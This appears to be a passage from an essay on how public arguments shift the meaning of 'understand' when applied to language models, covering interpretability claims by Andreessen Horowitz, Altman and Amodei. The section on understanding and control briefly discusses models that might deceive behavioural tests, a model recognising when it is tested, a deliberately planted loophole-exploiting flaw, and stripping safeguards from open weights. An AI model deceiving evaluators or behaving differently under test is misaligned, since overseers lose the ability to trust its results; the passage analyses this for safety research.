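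Lithium is an even clearer case, because the reasoning that led to its use was wrong. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a substance in the urine of manic patients caused their illness. He used lithium salts in his experiments mainly because one of them dissolved well enough. When he injected the salts into guinea pigs, the animals became calm, probably because the dose had made them ill. In 1949 he reported that lithium had helped ten patients with mania. It is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, although its mechanism remains uncertain.

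A treatment can work even if the person who discovered it was wrong about the cause, and the same is true of an edit to a language model. To establish that lithium works, doctors gave it to patients and compared the results, which required no theory of mania.

Explanations can still lead to treatments that trial and error might have missed. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz found that people who had died with Parkinson's disease had very little dopamine in parts of their brains. Dopamine can't pass from the blood into the brain, so doctors tried levodopa, which can, and which the brain turns into dopamine. It allowed some patients who could hardly move to walk again. But doctors could replace the missing dopamine without knowing what the brain computes with it. After several years of treatment, many patients develop involuntary movements, which the dopamine shortage alone doesn't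 explain.

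## How public arguments shift the meaning of "understand"

Equivocation is an error in which a word has one meaning in a premise and another in the conclusion. A patient would make this error if she reasoned that her test for a disease came back positive, so she had received positive news. "Positive" first means that the test found the disease, and then that the news is welcome.

A shift in the meaning of "understand" is harder to notice because people who understand most machines in one sense usually understand them in the others. Someone who wrote an ordinary program can usually explain its steps, predict roughly what it will do and repair it. People often understand brains and language models in one sense but not another, so an argument can start with one sense and end with a different one. A reader can find the shift by numbering the lines of the argument and marking the sense each line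 requires. The argument may still be sound, but only if understanding in the first sense brings understanding in the second.

### The "resolved" black box

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter defending open-source AI, mainly models that anyone can download. The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, were among those who signed it. People who want safety rules for AI often point out that models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can see. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the firm replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not specify the advances, and it later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. On 6 December Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made much the same claim to a US Senate forum in *Written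 Statement of Martin Casado* (2023).

Researchers working on the problem were astonished. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Carmack later explained that he hadn't proofread it. He called it "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue". Casado also admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. But according to *Lies and deception* (2024), an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter page months later. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT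 and elsewhere, describes problems that were still unsolved in 2025.

Casado's statement gives the fuller argument. He wrote that open-source software is safe because thousands or even millions of people look through every line for flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". Applied to AI, the argument is roughly this:

1. Anyone can inspect every part of an open model. (structure)
2. Recent advances let people work out from the parts how the model reaches its conclusions. (algorithm)
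3. So the public will find and fix the model's flaws, and heavy regulation is unnecessary. (control)

The first line is true of a model whose developer publishes the weights. The second is the claim that Carmack and Casado withdrew. Without it, the argument relies on two meanings of "open", that people are free to look at something and that they can make sense of it. A good programmer who is free to look at the code of ordinary software can usually make sense of it. But a million people, each reading one weight a second, could read all eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B in a little over two hours and still not know why the model ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

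The firm may have been referring to the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic described a month before the letter, but that work covered only a small one-layer model.

A weaker argument for publishing weights is sound, because people can study open models and sometimes find and correct a flaw, as Transluce did with the 9.11 error. But this doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary. Publishing also carries a risk, since people who have a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, as Amodei notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

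### Opaque brains and equal trust

In 2024 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether not understanding the company's models was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. According to the Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, Altman eventually answered that people generally considered the systems safe and robust. He added that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, yet people know that Thompson can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. As a defence of releasing models, the comparison needs four steps:

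1. Nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron. (structure and algorithm)
2. People can still trust a person, because they have seen him follow rules and can ask for his reasons. (prediction)
3. Nobody understands a language model unit by unit. (structure and algorithm)
4. So people can trust a language model to the same degree. (prediction)

The first three lines are roughly right, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Nobody can track every molecule in a thunderstorm, but that isn't a reason to trust thunderstorms. Altman's argument also needs the premise that models follow rules as reliably as people do and explain themselves equally well. Similarly, Hinton's remark that AI systems are as obscure as brains isn't evidence of how far to trust either.

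People's explanations of themselves are a lower standard than Altman implied. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

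In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to swap the photographs, then asked participants why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually gave a reason. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

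These people sincerely gave plausible reasons for choices whose causes they couldn't observe. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 similarly described carrying the 1, though the model had used another method. Both experiments involved trivial choices, however, and someone who says she was late because the road was closed is usually right.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. They cite evidence that human decisions are opaque, and suspect that critics overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that supports this suspicion. Some American states require companies that hire by algorithm to explain the steps, but nobody requires judges, recruiters and doctors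 to explain every decision. Bonezzi's team thinks the difference arises because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. "Transparent" is as ambiguous here as "understood":

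| What "transparent" means | Is AI at least as transparent as people? | Would that answer the concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can inspect the parts (structure) | Yes, if they have the weights | No, because they may learn little from them |
| It gives reasons in words | Language models do, though few decision systems did in 2019 | Only if the reasons are accurate |
| Others can tell how it will act in new situations (prediction) | Often not | Largely |

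The first premise is most clearly true in the structure sense, but the second is plausible only in the prediction sense. Hill's own objection is that critics worry because AI is opaque in a very different way from people, not because it lacks a transparency that people have. People have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong, and much less of how models do.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard in two kinds of situation. One practical reason to hold models to a higher standard is scale. A recruiter with a prejudice against applicants from one town harms applicants to one firm, whereas a model with the same prejudice harms applicants to every firm that uses it. On the other hand, the prejudice is easier to detect in the model. An auditor can give it a thousand applications twice, changing only the town, but a human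 recruiter would notice the repetition.

The part of Altman's argument that holds up is that people can reasonably rely on something without understanding it in the algorithm sense, as doctors did with lithium. But doctors relied on lithium because of its results in patients, so how much people should trust a model depends on its own record, not on how poorly brains are understood.

### From ignorance to consciousness

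Zakai suspects that some people reason from "we don't know how these networks work" to "so they could be conscious". Written out, the argument is:

1. Nobody understands how language models work. (algorithm)
2. Nobody can rule out consciousness in a system that nobody understands. (algorithm)
3. So language models may be conscious.

The word "may" changes meaning in this argument, while "understand" keeps the same sense. The premises show at most that language models may be conscious in the sense that, for all anyone knows, they are. That is also true of many possibilities nobody takes seriously. People who conclude that the models may be conscious usually mean that there is a real chance they are. Zakai thinks the starting point is correct but that this stronger conclusion doesn't follow from it.

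Probability theory shows what the leap would require. Let C mean that a system is conscious and I that nobody understands it. Then

P(C | I) / P(not C | I) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(I | C) / P(I | not C)]

Ignorance raises the odds of consciousness only if the last bracket is greater than one, that is, if people are more likely to be ignorant about a conscious system than about an unconscious one. That may be true, since conscious systems are probably complicated, and complicated systems are hard to understand. But people already know that language models are complicated, and once they have allowed for that, their failure to explain the models is little further evidence of consciousness. National economies are also complicated and poorly understood, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

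The opposite argument starts from the builders' knowledge:

1. People understand language models, because they designed and built them. (construction, structure and task)
2. If people understand a system, they can see that nothing in it is conscious. (algorithm)
3. So language models are not conscious.

This argument does equivocate on "understand". Someone who had followed every step of a model's processing might be able to say what it lacks, but knowing the training code and the list of parts is not enough. The second line is doubtful even if "understand" means knowing the algorithm. If neuroscientists one day explained every step by which a brain registers toothache, the patient would still feel the same pain.

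A better argument for or against a model being conscious would start from a theory of what consciousness requires and then check whether the model meets those requirements. Sometimes understanding the model in the structure sense is enough to check this. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, for instance, holds that conscious vision depends on signals that travel back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. A transformer's designers know, without studying its weights, that it has no such signals while it computes a single token. But it does take each new token back in as input, and someone who accepts Lamme's theory would have to decide whether that counts as such a signal.

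Other theories of consciousness depend on what the model computes, so applying them requires understanding in the algorithm sense. Amodei suggests that if researchers found only superficial pattern-matching, models would be unlikely to deserve moral consideration, while computation like that in animal brains might count in their favour. He also says nobody could rely on a model's own statements about its welfare, because training might accidentally have taught it to pretend to be fine. Interpretability could provide better evidence, but philosophers and scientists would still disagree about which theory of consciousness to apply.

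### Only the next token

Some people argue that nothing about language models is left to explain:

1. Developers train language models to predict the next token. (construction)
2. So all a language model does is predict the next token. (task)
3. So people know how it works. (algorithm)

Keller and Eisenmann quote a related argument by the AI ethicist David Leslie, who concluded from the training objective that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". Keller and Eisenmann call it a misconception that a simple objective implies simple processing, and they compare training with evolution. Evolution in effect selects animals for surviving and reproducing, yet animals have come to defend territories and form friendships. A biologist who knew only what evolution selects for would not know how animals do either.

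The first line is already incomplete, because the later stages of training reward something other than guessing how an existing text continues.

The second line is true in a sense that rules out almost nothing. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of producing any text is

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the earlier ones. Any way of producing text can be described like this, including a novelist's. If we had a complete list of the probabilities of each word a novelist might write next, we could correctly call her a next-word predictor, but we would understand her methods no better than before.

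The third line doesn't follow, because many algorithms can perform the same task. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up measurements in a table, and the other calculates d = ½gt². On one test the table gets 83 per cent right and the formula 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, it can't answer for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres. Both programs predict how far things fall, so that description doesn't explain how either one works.

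People sometimes say "it's only statistics" instead of "it only predicts the next token". But as Zakai notes, whether training produces only statistical algorithms is still an open question. People who say "it's only statistics" to show that nothing is left to explain are assuming the answer to that question.

The next-token argument is still a fair reply to anyone who claims a model has abilities beyond its arithmetic. But someone who knew only the arithmetic would not have known that features for "rabbit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the rhyming line.

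### Understanding and control

Amodei opened his 2025 essay by agreeing that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that AI companies don't understand their own creations. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A common argument goes further than he does:

1. Nobody understands how language models work. (algorithm)
2. Nobody can control what nobody understands. (control)
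3. So nobody can control language models. (control)

The second line is false as a general rule. Doctors controlled psychosis with chlorpromazine for years before anyone knew how it worked, and developers change models' behavior every day by retraining them. Understanding doesn't guarantee control either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that being able to read an AI's thoughts doesn't automatically let anyone arrange them as they like.

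Amodei's own argument is narrower and harder to dismiss. He says that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't meaningfully predict behaviour they haven't seen yet, and so struggle to rule it out. Tests that only observe a model's behaviour are least reliable for detecting deception, because a deceptive model might pass them. He compares relying on such tests to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

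Even for an honest model, testing has limits that are easy to calculate. Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability p in each conversation, and developers run n test conversations without seeing it. The largest p that would still give such a clean result 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After a million tests with no dangerous conversations, the probability p of a dangerous conversation could still be about three in a million, or 3,000 in every billion conversations. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. That assumption is less justified when a model can recognize a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

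So the argument works if its conclusion is that testing alone can't rule out rare or concealed behaviour. Understanding a model in the algorithm sense is one way to detect more of it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic's goal was for such tools to detect most problems reliably by 2027. In December 2026 its interpretability team still did not think them reliable enough to be the main defence. Developers can also limit the damage a model could do without understanding it, for instance by not giving it access to a bank account.

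Whether the ignorance is unprecedented depends on what counts as technology. Brewers and doctors used things they couldn't explain, and Amodei himself compares training a model to growing a plant. In a footnote he lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain among the many systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Guest and colleagues point out that databases can also behave unpredictably, but this doesn't answer Amodei, because an engineer can usually trace a database's fault through code that somebody wrote. His claim is easier to defend if he limits it to software, because probably no earlier program was so widely used while its makers knew so little about the steps by which it worked.

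### "Not fully" and "not at all"

The headline on the Inquirer's article says that OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works. Altman actually said "We certainly have not solved interpretability", which means that OpenAI's understanding is incomplete, not that it has none. The same month, he told Harvard Magazine (2024) that he thought people could understand these systems "in important ways", but that he wasn't sure anyone could say exactly what every artificial neuron was doing, or that this was the right goal.

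Experts add to the confusion when they speak loosely. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did pioneering work on interpretability, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". He almost certainly didn't mean that his own field had found nothing. Amodei wrote that it would be unacceptable for humanity to be "totally ignorant" of how powerful AI works, but the same essay describes 30 million features and several circuits. Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that we don't know how AIs think, then corrected himself in the next sentence: "Or at least, we don't know much."

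The claim that nobody understands anything about language models makes any new finding look sensational, and a single finding is enough to refute it. Andreessen Horowitz made the opposite mistake by treating partial progress as a solution. Amodei more accurately says that interpretability is not "an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it somewhat easier to diagnose a model's problems.

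### People who understand models and models that understand language

"LLM understanding" can mean people's understanding of a language model or the model's understanding of language. The two are largely independent. A Frenchwoman understands French, although no neuroscientist can explain how. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. So when someone argues that models can't understand language because engineers know how they work, or that they must understand it because nobody knows how they work, the conclusion doesn't follow.

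The questions are connected in one way, which depends on what it takes for a machine to understand. Chen and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of account. On ability-based accounts, a system understands something if it performs well enough, including on new kinds of problem. On model-based accounts, it needs the right internal representations or algorithms. They describe a network that learned from taxi journeys and became good at predicting routes, although the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. The network does well on an ability-based account but badly on a model-based one. Someone with an ability-based view can therefore judge whether a model understands English without examining its internals, but someone with a model-based view has to wait for interpretability researchers to find out what is inside.

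There is the same dispute about failures. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to recognize that she could see the popcorn, and he concluded that it probably had no grasp of other minds. Later researchers found that spelling out such physical implications removed many of the errors, which suggests that the model's difficulty was partly with physical reasoning rather than with reasoning about minds. Keller and Eisenmann think it is a mistake to treat such abilities as either present at a human level or absent. This mistake again confuses "not fully" with "not at all", but about the model's understanding instead of people's.

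### Writing a clear claim

Chen and colleagues propose a procedure for checking claims that a machine understands something. The person checking first specifies the system, the target and the notion of understanding, then judges whether the evidence justifies a claim that broad. Claims that people understand a machine need similar care. A clear claim of this kind specifies the system, the behaviour, the sense of "understand", the degree, the evidence and, ideally, a date.

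Andreessen Horowitz's sentence about "recent advancements" could then have read: "As of October 2023, researchers understand a one-layer language model in the structure sense well enough to describe what many of its roughly 4,000 features respond to. Their evidence is that people found most of these features much easier to interpret than the model's individual units." This would have been accurate, but it would have given the president no reason to think anyone could check GPT-4's reasoning.

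Amodei's sentence "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" would become: "As of March 2025, Anthropic's researchers understand, in the algorithm sense, some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers short prompts. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but it left out most of what happened inside the model. They tested the steps they found by changing features and observing the model's answers."
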